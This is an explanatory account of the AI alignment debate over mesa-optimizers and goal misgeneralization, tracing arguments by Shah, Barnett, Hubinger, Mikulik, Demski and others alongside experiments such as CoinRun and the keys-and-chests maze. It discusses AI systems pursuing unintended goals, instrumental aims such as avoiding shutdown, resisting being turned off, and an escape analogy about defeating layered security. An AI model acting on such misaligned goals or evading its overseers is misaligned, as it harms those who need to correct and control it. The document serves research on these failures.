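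His view did weaken the argument from *convergent instrumental subgoals*, which are intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, that help with almost any final goal. If an AI system maximizes some objective, you can predict that it will have such aims without knowing what the objective is. Shah observed that people pursue them only to some extent, and that you can often persuade people to want something else. In the notes of another conversation, someone objected that this argument for risk doesn't require a separation between intelligence and goals. Shah agreed, but said that it does require systems to be optimizing some objective function, which he doubted. The reply was that people who want useful work done will build systems that optimize objectives, because other systems would waste resources at random.

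Little of Shah's optimism about AI depended on this doubt. In the interview he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against humans, even without extra work by people worried about the long-term future. AI Impacts listed his reasons in order of weight. The first was that AI would develop gradually, which would let researchers notice and correct problems, and the last was his doubt about separate objectives.

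### What Shah wrote in the newsletter

Anyone who read only Shah's newsletter could conclude that he reversed his position during 2019. In issue 58 of the Alignment Newsletter, from June, he called mesa-optimizers quite likely given artificial general intelligence and wrote that a misaligned one was the source of existential risk that worried him most at the time. He also noticed a trade-off in the paper. Anything that pushes training toward heuristics makes a mesa-optimizer less likely, but if one appears anyway, the same pressure makes its objective more likely to be only a rough proxy for the intended one.

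The same issue already contained a sign of his doubts, in its coverage of a post by the researcher Abram Demski about two kinds of optimization. In *selection*, a system evaluates many options and chooses one. In *control*, it steers along a single path, like a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly every route and compare the results. Shah thought that most of what people call intelligence was closer to control, whereas the paper's definition of an optimizer describes selection.

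By December he was much more direct. Issue 78 discussed a post in which Matthew Barnett argued that networks could fail badly without any internal search. Shah thought it "very unlikely" that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers as the paper defined them. He still expected *malign generalization*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but does something worse than if it had simply failed, so he hoped researchers would not concentrate only on systems that search explicitly. He also warned that Barnett had written the post right after a conversation with him, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence.

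Early in 2020, Barnett published a second post, about an agent that switches between heuristics. Shah's comment was more guarded this time. He generally agreed that powerful agents could follow heuristics rather than search, but said that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing.

### Two meanings of one word

In June 2020, Shah seemed to change his mind again. Alex Flint had proposed defining optimization by what a system does to its surroundings rather than by its internal structure, and Shah used this definition in a reply to argue that "Deep learning AGI implies mesa optimization".

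Shah reasoned that deep learning needs a great deal of data. If developers applied it separately to every task, it would have to relearn how the world works each time and could never reach human performance on all of them. So if developers do reach general intelligence mainly through deep learning, they must have used it to create a new system that can take on many tasks itself, and that system would be the general intelligence.

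Someone asked about a possible exception, in which developers train a giant model to predict a large amount of real-world data, then add an interface that takes a task and consults the model about how to do it. The questioner suggested that the combined system might be as capable as a person but didn't seem like mesa-optimization. Shah agreed that it didn't fit the paper's definition, but said he didn't like that definition. By "mesa-optimizer" he usually meant that "running the model parameters instantiates a computation that does 'reasoning'", and the combined system would qualify.

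Shah thought it very unlikely that powerful systems would run an explicit search for an explicitly represented objective. But he thought it likely that they would reason, and so would be mesa-optimizers as he used the term. The two predictions are largely compatible, because a system can reason without scoring a list of options against a stored objective.

Shah's earlier statements also fit this reading. In issue 58, he called mesa-optimizers likely and used humans, produced by evolution, as his example of a learned optimizer. According to issue 78, humans would not meet the paper's definition, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that we then try to maximize. In the August interview, Shah described a mesa-optimizer as, more or less, a system that had acquired its own way to learn. He gave a 60% to 70% chance that general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer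 if it came within two decades from roughly current methods, and he expected that same system to be the "mishmash".

He wasn't always consistent about it. In the same interview he explained the idea with minimax, which is a clear case of explicit search. He may also have become more doubtful between June and December. The newsletter makes it hard to tell a change of mind from a change in how strictly he used the word. The confusion remained about two years after the reply to Flint, when someone read that neither Shah nor the writer expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, quoted the 2020 comment, and asked whether Shah had changed his views.

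Shah recognized that the looser meaning has a drawback. He argued that training will produce a general reasoner, but his argument "doesn't say much about what task that AI will be optimizing for". The system might, for example, work on whatever a person asks it to do. The paper's definition made a more specific prediction about what researchers would find inside a network, so it was easier to prove wrong.

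### The cost of comparing plans

In 2022 a commenter with a similar view gave two further reasons to doubt learned search, in response to a proposal to make AI safe by finding the search inside a trained network and pointing it at a better target. The proposal would work only if the network had a search that could be redirected, and the commenter thought the systems that matter probably wouldn't have one.

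Shah's first reason was that learned search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He gave such claims a low prior probability and found the arguments for this one too weak to raise it much. The strength of this reason depends on the alternative. "Heuristics" covers an enormous range of possible mechanisms, so it starts with an advantage over any precise proposal, partly because it is vague.

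The second reason was limited computation. A model can't consider $10^{100}$ plans and pick the best if it has only $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the selection happens in coming up with those plans. By the paper's measure, picking one plan from $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits, and comparing a million plans supplies only about 20, so whatever proposes the plans has to supply the other 312.

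One participant accepted this but still thought search was worth having. If a system's plans are any good and it can judge them better than chance, comparing a hundred or so can improve the result a great deal. With perfect judgment and plans whose quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Planning is also useful for problems without existing examples, where a system has to explore deliberately before it can have good heuristics.

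Another participant objected that search doesn't require trying every option. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to extend first. A program can produce such estimates automatically by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance. The same method works for any destination, so a system could search efficiently without tying its heuristics to one goal.

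The commenter then distinguished a system that is entirely a search directed at a single goal from one that uses search as a tool for one small problem after another. In the first, gradient descent would favor shortcuts that work only for that goal, and changing the target would leave them in place. The second might be easier to redirect, but the commenter didn't consider it a mesa-optimizer and asked what its mesa-objective would be. The defender of the proposal answered that the search could call itself on smaller problems, and that researchers would need to change only the target of the outermost call.

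In reply, the commenter called the design plausible and accepted that the efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it, but still expected systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing "a more cursory role".

They also disagreed about whether you could redirect an adult human's search. The commenter doubted that you could, even if you were able to read and edit the brain. The defender thought you basically could, since employers already give people quite arbitrary tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and people work out how to do them. But the defender added that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits and hardly use this ability.

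## Matthew Barnett's examples of failure without search

Shah and his critics argued mostly about whether heuristics could make a system capable. Matthew Barnett was more interested in whether a system that runs on heuristics could fail in the way described in the 2019 paper. In September 2019, Hubinger suggested that researchers deliberately produce a mesa-optimizer to study, and a few days later Barnett proposed a simple maze game for doing so. By December he had decided that a network could fail in his maze exactly as he had predicted without being a mesa-optimizer.

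### Keys and chests

In Barnett's game, an agent moves around a maze that contains keys and locked chests. It picks up any key it touches, and each key opens one chest. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys.

During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. An agent that only tries to collect keys will do well, because it keeps running into chests on the way. Barnett planned to then move the agent to a much larger maze with many keys and few chests. If it found its way around easily but spent its time gathering keys it couldn't use, its skill would have carried over to the new maze but the intended objective would not. He compared this to people's appetite for calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and we still crave now that they are plentiful.

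One commenter expected the result to depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. With a full view, the best policy is to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which works just as well in the test maze. If the agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, it has to explore, and collecting every key it sees becomes a good habit. Another commenter liked the design but wasn't sure that key-collecting would be evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple.

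Barnett took this doubt much further in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* A small network could chase keys with one rule: move toward a key if you can see one, and otherwise follow the wall. The only selection happens at the end, when the program makes the move with the highest network output. The network never predicts where a move will lead and has no explicit objective for rating the result, though the final step could be called a tiny search over the available moves. By the paper's definition, the network isn't an optimizer, so its failure isn't a case of mesa-optimization.

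Barnett recommended the term "malign generalization" instead because it assumes nothing about the system's internals. His maze example doesn't quite meet his definition, which requires an outcome worse than complete failure. An agent that wastes its time on keys still opens a chest now and then, so it does better than a broken agent that opens none.

### Are people mesa-optimizers?

Barnett's other objection concerned humans, the paper's model case of a learned optimizer. He wrote that humans clearly don't fit its definition, because most of their optimizing is implicit. A commenter replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for one that served their aim. Barnett agreed that a person who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would count, and that terrorist organizations might deliberate like this. But he had in mind more typical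 behavior, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to others and working at a job.

In those cases, he thought, the brain usually compares three or four alternatives at most, so most of the work goes into coming up with them. He also saw little reason to believe that the brain scores them against an explicit objective. By the paper's measure, picking one option out of four supplies only two bits, but twenty such choices in a row supply 40 bits, as many as picking one item out of a trillion. The choosing can therefore still matter when each list of options is short.

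The commenter argued instead that the choosing also trains the heuristics. If people's habits come from earlier comparisons, then the comparisons may matter most even though the habits directly produce most behavior. The commenter also asked why an objective stored in the connections of a neural network shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett granted that this would be a bit like having an objective function, but not an explicit one, since nobody could easily extract it. That makes the definition depend on the available tools, so better neuroscience could make a person count as a mesa-optimizer without any change in the person's brain.

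Barnett summed up his case by arguing that humans are dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers, so a system can be dangerous without being one. The argument's weak point is that people sometimes plan explicitly. One commenter gave the examples of someone trying to get out of debt and a prisoner who spends an hour a day working on an escape. If people's most dangerous actions are the ones they plan, then humans are an example of danger from search, even if they search only occasionally.

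Barnett replied that treating people as maximizers of some function leads to predictable mistakes. If evolution had tried to keep humans devoted to spreading their genes by modeling them this way, the model would soon have failed. This is a good reason not to expect one objective to explain everything a person does, but it doesn't answer the commenter, whose point only required part of the behavior to come from explicit planning.

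### The lander and the red crater

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, couldn't see why Barnett wanted to fall back on malign generalization without a concrete failure in mind. Barnett admitted he hadn't argued the point adequately, and said there was about a 50% chance he would write a post with detailed examples. The post appeared on January 12, 2020.

The post describes an agent whose top level is a list of cases. The agent works out which situation it is in, carries out the response stored for that situation, and looks again. Programmers call this kind of list a switch statement. Barnett's example is a simulated lunar lander, which developers reward for coming down on a landing pad. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, but every pad in training also happens to be red. The lander could end up with a policy like this one:

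```
repeat until landed:
    find the red patch in the camera image
    if it is off to the left:     drift left
    if it is off to the right:    drift right
    if it is directly below:      sink slowly
```

The program doesn't consider alternative moves or predict their effects, and no line of it states a goal. If the pad on the real mission is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer skillfully to the crater and land in it. Barnett conceded in a note that "catastrophic" might be too strong for a safe landing in the wrong place. He suggested imagining a vehicle that veers into the crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions. That version meets his definition, since a vehicle that froze would have been better.

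Barnett pointed out that the lander located the red ground perfectly well. You could say that it has a goal its developers don't share just as easily as you could say that it mistook the crater for the pad. If it does have such a goal, learning more about the terrain won't correct its behavior. A commenter answered that talk of goals is as anthropomorphic as talk of mistakes. Another commenter offered an example from nature, the death spirals in which ants follow one another in a circle. Each ant may be following simple rules that normally help the colony find things, and nobody would guess the spiral from those rules.

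The lander example shows that a system can fail competently without searching. But the lander is too simple to worry anyone, and Barnett wanted to show that agents of this type could be powerful. He imagined replacing the thruster commands with large subroutines, such as one that proves a given theorem and one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Because the subroutines could be arbitrarily complicated, he saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent. Some subroutines could even run powerful searches of their own.

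### Is a list of cases an objective?

Hubinger replied that this sounded like "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement", which fits the paper's framework. The list sets the objective, and the subroutines optimize for it. Hubinger considered such *piecewise objectives*, which have different parts for different situations, quite natural. They shouldn't be much of a problem for transparency tools, because a switch statement is easy to read and most of the complexity is in the optimization. A harder case would be an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the search, so that the search's results affect what the agent aims for next, perhaps many layers deep. Hubinger thought that humans seem to work like this and that AI systems might too.

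Barnett responded with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. He found it more natural to just describe the two cases than to say that the person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. You could likewise say, correctly, that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its source code makes it display, but this adds no information beyond the source code.

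The calculator is a much better example for Barnett than the coin. The two-part objective in the coin example is short and explains a great deal, since knowing that the coin landed heads lets you predict years of behavior, from the courses the person takes to the jobs they apply for. The calculator's "objective" is as long as the program and explains nothing new. So Hubinger is right about lists with a few branches, but Barnett is right once there are a great many. Just 20 yes-or-no features of a situation can be combined in more than a million ways, and an agent that responds differently to most of those combinations has no objective worth extracting. Neither of them had evidence about which kind of list training would produce.

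Researchers can test for this by checking whether a short description of an agent's goals predicts what it does in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran this test on 108 agents they had trained to reach colored shapes in small mazes. Some agents had learned one target and others two in succession. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

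If an agent has consistent preferences, you don't need 276 separate facts to describe them. You can give each object a score and predict the choice between A and B from the difference:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, with equal scores giving 50%. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

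A compact account of goals describes these agents better than a long list of cases does, so Barnett's calculator is the wrong comparison. His point about search still holds, because a network could make the same choices without search by moving toward whatever looks most like its old target. The agents tended to choose by shape more than color, as you might expect from a rule about appearances.

### Where the skill comes from

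Another commenter asked whether an agent could compute the fastest route to Paris without search. If the impressive subroutines all search, the agent is hardly an example of what heuristics can do. The commenter also asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well in the same environments. To illustrate, the commenter described a program that cries when it is in pain, grins at an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action that will lead to the most grandchildren. Removing the crying and grinning would leave much the same kind of system.

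Barnett answered that the failure in his example comes from the agent's list of cases, not its search. The route planner may find the best way to Paris every time, but the agent will still fail if the list sends it to Paris when it should have gone somewhere else. The commenter, who had read the post as a claim about agents that never search, accepted this and withdrew the objection.

Barnett's answer implies that someone who tried to make this agent safe by finding its search and reading off the objective would learn nothing about why it fails. They would find a route planner that accepts any destination, but the failure comes from the part that picks the destination.

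Barnett wanted to show that agents of this type could compete with agents that search, but his answer depends partly on allowing them to contain searches. A network like that would confirm much of the paper's prediction about learned search. Hubinger accepted that simple agents such as the lander could fail competently. He still thought, though he was "pretty uncertain", that a system would need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, and nothing in Barnett's post rules this out.

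### What trained agents did

Barnett had described how networks might fail, but nobody had yet trained one to test this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran his maze with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the corner of the screen. This looks more like a rule triggered by the sight of a key than like a plan, though an agent that searched with a mistaken model of the game might do the same.

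Langosco and colleagues called this kind of competent failure *goal misgeneralization*. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept moving right, past the coin, and its small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved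 the agent's behavior.

Another of their tests bears on whether an objective can be extracted from a trained network. The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. The researchers then made the wall passable. An actor that pursued what the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Many people would look for the agent's objective in the critic first, and doing so would have led them to predict the wrong behavior.

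None of this showed whether the agents searched. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization and that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". That fits Barnett's request for a way to study the failure without first settling how the network works.

Shah, by then at DeepMind, helped turn this approach into a definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which explicitly dropped the 2019 paper's assumptions about internal structure. Under this definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if its behavior in a new setting fits some unintended goal but not the intended one, even though it has the abilities the intended goal requires. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

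In one of their examples, an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it learns to do this by following an expert bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept collecting penalties, which it could have observed and learned from. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so this agent did worse than one that had broken down, as Barnett's definition requires.

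They found something similar in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns before working out an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. A simple rule of asking at least one question first explains this without a search.

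### Rarer clues and built-in switches

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) investigated why training would leave such a rule in place when the reward is correct. It used three small games, including a new version of Barnett's. In that game, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers mixed some levels like the test ones into training and varied the proportion. Ordinary training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until about 10% of the training levels were of this type.

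Part of the explanation is that pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward very little during training. If 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that gets all of them wrong loses at most 1% of the available reward. Training may stop before it removes a loss that small.

They addressed this by choosing training levels by *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns on a level and the most any agent could earn there. An agent that chases keys has high regret where chests are rare, so it gets more practice on those levels. This reduced the problem in most of their experiments. But in Keys and Chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own best attempts, and the agent rarely did well by luck when there were few chests. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, their most flexible method worked in all three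 games, even when the informative levels were extremely rare.

This remedy works the same way whether the network searches or follows rules, which supports Barnett's preference for the broader term. To use it, developers need some levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and a reward they can trust on those levels.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built something close to a switch-case agent out of a small language model. They trained it on sample answers from two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

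The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with the label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On questions with the label B it fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer them, but training had selected Alice, who refuses questions with the label B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model became Bob and refused the questions labeled A. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't assume any planning or intention by the model. They put the two sets of rules into the model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create them.

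## A looser notion of goal-directedness

Barnett's preferred term, malign generalization, covers any competent failure that is worse than a breakdown. His red-seeking lander qualifies, and so would a lander that did something different and equally destructive on every mission. Several people who discussed his December 2019 post agreed that the paper's definition of an optimizer was too narrow, but thought he risked discarding too much along with it. You would want to know if a system's failures all push toward the same outcome, and you might be able to find out without locating a search inside the system.

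### Shah's three levels

In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Shah sorted the possible worries into three levels:

1. **Most general:** the trained system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way.
2. **Middle:** it generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call the system goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective.
3. **Most specific:** it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are.

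Shah thought most readers of the 2019 paper started to worry about the most specific level. He wanted them to worry about the middle one and to test their proposed solutions against it. He wrote that they would ideally use the most general level, but that a proposal would probably fail there, and he didn't think this failure had to rule the proposal out. If people were going to worry about the wrong level by accident, he preferred one that was too general.

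His preference makes sense because a remedy that relies on fewer assumptions works on more systems. Adding training mazes with few chests can help whether or not the agent searches, but a tool that extracts the objective from a search is useless if the agent doesn't search. The most general level is harder to use in practice, because it's hard to know what to test if a system might fail in any way. At the middle level, you can ask what the system seems to be pursuing and then build situations where getting it would conflict with what you want.

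### Dennett's intentional stance

The middle level requires a way to tell that a system has a goal without looking inside it. For this, Shah relied on the *intentional stance*, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If you are playing against a chess program, you could in principle predict its next move from the electrical state of the chips, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from how the program is meant to work, the design stance. Neither is practical during a game. You will do much better if you assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and predict what such a player would do. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

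The method also works on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is 18. But this goal has very little content. With different wiring, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a car, and you can predict everything the device will do from a description of its switch alone.

Barnett thought that people often take the intentional stance because they lack a better model. You might call something an optimizer because you know that it searches, or because optimization is the best model you have until you can look inside. He suspected that we call human brains optimizers for the second reason. They look like optimizers from the outside, but he expected the description to stop fitting when you examined particular decisions.

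Vladimir Mikulik, the co-author of the 2019 paper who had called optimization "too much theory", thought goals were more than an observer's interpretation. Neuroscientists can study the brain processes that function as goals, and people experience their own motives directly. On this view, the intentional stance lets people start talking about goals before they understand the mechanism, and a later theory of the mechanism could correct it.

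### Which part of the theory to keep

Mikulik separated two claims that the paper had linked. The first, labeled "Optimisers", is that agents are well described as optimizers. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that a system's own goals are in general distinct from the reward, however the system is best described. Mikulik was happy to drop the first claim but wanted to keep the second, which was already the subject of *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 summer-school talk.

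Mesa≠Base could explain some malign generalization. A system that competently pursues a goal arbitrarily different from the reward can produce results that are arbitrarily bad by the standard of the reward. Humans, whom Barnett used as a counterexample to the paper's definition, fit this claim easily because they want many things besides spreading their genes.

Barnett answered that when you don't understand a phenomenon, you should describe what you observe and leave your theory out, because a wrong theory will lead you to wrong conclusions. Researchers who assume that a network is an optimizer might spend years trying to extract an objective it doesn't have. Mikulik accepted the principle but thought talking only about malign generalization was "too limiting". Mikulik suspected that solutions would come from taking a definite view of how agents are structured, explaining why it applies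 to real systems, and finding ways to exploit that structure. Mesa-optimization might not be the right view, but Mikulik thought the right one would have something to do with goal-directedness.

Barnett then proposed redefining "mesa-optimizer" in terms of the intentional stance. Mikulik wanted a term that pointed to the gap between the two goals without taking a position on what goals are. Mikulik considered "inner alignment" but found it not quite specific enough. Shah liked the term, and Mikulik agreed it was basically right. The disagreement was smaller than the exchange over terms suggests, because Mikulik usually had the middle level in mind when saying "mesa-optimiser", while admitting that "strictly that's sinful".

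### Alice, Bob and Carol

One commenter thought Barnett was wrong to dismiss explicit search just because people do so little of it, and asked him to imagine designing a prison for three inmates. Alice is obsessed with escaping. She eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her get out. Carol would walk through an open door if she found one, but she spends her days reading, working and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on escape. He watches the guards and explores the grounds for about 30 minutes, scattered through the day, and thinks hard for 30 minutes before he goes to sleep.

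Bob's psychology is much more like Carol's, but he poses the same kind of problem for the prison's architect as Alice does. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets past all five only if they happen to fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Alice and Bob look for a situation in which all five layers fail at once. If Alice plots for 16 hours a day, Bob plots for one, and progress depends only on hours spent, a plan that takes her a month will take him 16 months, which is still short enough to matter if he is serving ten years.

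The commenter concluded that the important question is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behavior, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

Shah agreed that Bob was dangerous, but said the argument for risk had never depended on the paper's definition. He described the risk as a system's capabilities carrying over to new situations when its objective does not, using "objective" in the intentional-stance sense, and this description covers Bob. But he thought the definition did matter for solutions. Someone who accepts the paper's definition might build a tool to find the mesa-objective in a network's parameters and check that it is the intended one. Shah didn't think this would work for systems like Bob.

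The example doesn't fully support his pessimism, because Bob plans for half an hour every night, and a tool that detected this planning might reveal its goal. The tool would be more likely to fail if it were designed to find a single objective behind everything Bob did. If you used it while he was in the library, it might indicate that he wanted to finish a novel. Researchers would have to know that there were several aims to look for, and recognize the dangerous one while it was inactive. A search for planning would miss the time Bob spends watching guards, which could be pure habit, but under the intentional stance that time would count as part of the escape.

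### Steering without comparing

Abram Demski had raised a related complaint in June 2019 in *Selection vs Control*, a direct response to the paper. Demski argued that people used "optimizer" for two very different things and that the paper had excluded one of them without an obviously good reason.

A selection process, which scores many options before it outputs one, can try any option at any time. Trying one doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A controller such as a heat-seeking missile gets only one flight. Each turn affects which turns it can make next, and full feedback arrives too late to use. You can measure a selection process by comparing its output with an option picked at random. To say how well the missile did, you have to imagine flights it never made and decide which ones to count.

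Demski arranged some examples by how much they resemble agents:

| System | Senses and responds? | Target stored explicitly? | Searches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No |
| Plant | Yes, in many ways | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes, with a simple model of the target's position | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

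Only the chess program meets the paper's definition, but Demski thought systems start to look like agents somewhere before that point. The chess program is also both kinds of optimizer, because it has one chance to play each game well and chooses its moves by selection. Demski acknowledged that putting a search inside was the best known way to build a powerful controller, which supports the paper's expectation. A participant in the discussion went further and doubted that the missile example would scale, because a rocket that had to pick its own target and evade countermeasures would probably need some search.

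In August 2020, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks. A *mesa-searcher* is a network that runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner. A *mesa-controller* is a network that steers effectively toward an objective by any means, including search, thermostat-like rules or a memorized set of useful actions. As Demski recounted in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Richard Ngo objected that this second definition included any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally *myopic*, such as one that answers each question without regard for what happens afterwards. Such a system might give bad answers, but it wouldn't be steering the world toward any outcome. Demski wasn't sure how to define total myopia, so the boundary remained vague.

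Demski's main reason for the broader category was that equally effective systems are equally concerning, whatever algorithms they run. Another was that "search" has no clear boundary. Methods range from brute force, which tries everything, through searches guided by rules of thumb, methods that use a problem's structure to narrow down the answer in a few steps, formulas that produce the answer directly, and decision trees, to tables of stored answers. Demski proposed including them all to avoid having to decide which ones count as search.

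The formulas are especially interesting because they can have a separable objective without any search. Suppose a machine throws a ball at speed $v$ and has to hit a target on level ground at distance $R$. If you ignore air resistance, the right angle is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2}\arcsin\left(\frac{gR}{v^2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 meters per second, a target 30 meters away requires an angle of about 23.7 degrees. Change $R$ to 20 and the machine aims at about 14.7 degrees. It never compares two throws, yet its target is a single number that you could read or replace. A tool for reading objectives might therefore work on some networks that don't search.

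### Definitions that start from outside

Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization", published in June 2020, defined an optimizing system by its behavior, without reference to its internal structure. Such a system tends to move into a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. The system includes the surroundings as well as whatever acts on them. For example, a builder, a plot of land and a pile of bricks together form an optimizing system if a finished house reliably results, even when someone knocks down a wall and the builder has to put it back up.

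You can compare such systems by the range of starting points they can handle and the size of the disturbances they can recover from. A ball in a bowl is one such system, since it rolls back to the bottom if you nudge it, but it recovers from very little else. A bottle cap isn't one, because it won't put spilled water back in the bottle.

Shah used the definition in his argument about general intelligence and deep learning, and in a version of the argument for AI risk. As AI systems become more general, they will tend to withstand more kinds of disturbance, which may include somebody trying to turn them off. You can state this worry without mentioning a search or a stored objective. But Shah noticed that accounting software would meet the definition too, since a person using it reliably ends up with correct accounts. He tried to exclude such cases by requiring the system to cope with any change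 in the person's behavior. He and Flint agreed that the definition made it hard to talk about what a system is trying to do. For example, if a household robot never locks up the puppies, you can't tell from its behavior whether it is unable or unwilling to.

That same month, Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behavior. Researchers care about it because they want to predict whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends on what the system does. If two systems acted identically in every possible situation but only one counted as goal-directed, the label would not help researchers predict either safety or usefulness.

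Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, from September 2020, treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and lists six abilities that contribute to it. A strongly goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world, considers a wide range of plans, and judges them by their outcomes. It also considers effects that are large or far in the future, acts as a unified whole, and adapts when circumstances change. Ngo's account loosens the notion only partly, because considering plans and judging them by outcomes comes close to explicit search. But a system can have some of the abilities and lack others. Bob, for instance, has most of them for an hour a day, but he doesn't act as a unified whole in trying to escape.

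Shimi's argument is sound for two systems that behave identically in every situation. But nobody can observe a system in every situation, so in practice you have to predict how it will behave in those you haven't seen. Knowing about abilities such as planning helps with this, even if you ultimately care only about behavior. If you know that a system considers long plans, you have a reason to expect long plans in situations where you have never tested it.

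### Networks that learn to learn

In August 2020, people tried to apply these terms to an actual network and disagreed. Adam Scholl had written a post about DeepMind research in which a recurrent network learned to play *bandit problems*, where a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Each episode had new odds. After training, the researchers froze the network's parameters so that gradient descent could no longer change them, but the network still did better as an episode went on. It seemed to have acquired its own learning procedure, which relied on its memory of the episode. Some readers took this as a real case of mesa-optimization.

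Shah found the result unsurprising. He argued that a good policy has to depend on what it observes, just as a network playing the video game Pong has to look at where the ball is. In a bandit problem, a good policy tries the machines and then sticks with the one that pays. He thought the experiment gave almost no evidence that the network had learned to search.

A player can improve within an episode by following a very simple rule. Suppose one of two machines pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player always stays after a win and switches after a loss. The first choice is a guess, so it pays out half the time. On every later turn, the player has a 75% chance of being at the better machine and wins 62.5% of the time. The results improve after a single turn, although the rule never changes. A player who keeps a running count of each machine's wins can approach 75%. Counting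 isn't search in the paper's sense either, although it looks more like learning than the first rule does.

Hubinger argued that when acting well requires learning something during the episode, the network has to do that learning itself, because the training algorithm can't update it on an action until it has taken that action. A participant complained that "learning" now meant too many things and asked everyone to stop using the word. Another pointed out that a specialized inner procedure can be much faster than the general one that produced it, which is a good reason to expect training to find it. For example, a network trained to adapt to many robot hands may need very few attempts to adjust to a new one, though it won't help with an unrelated task such as playing Dota 2.

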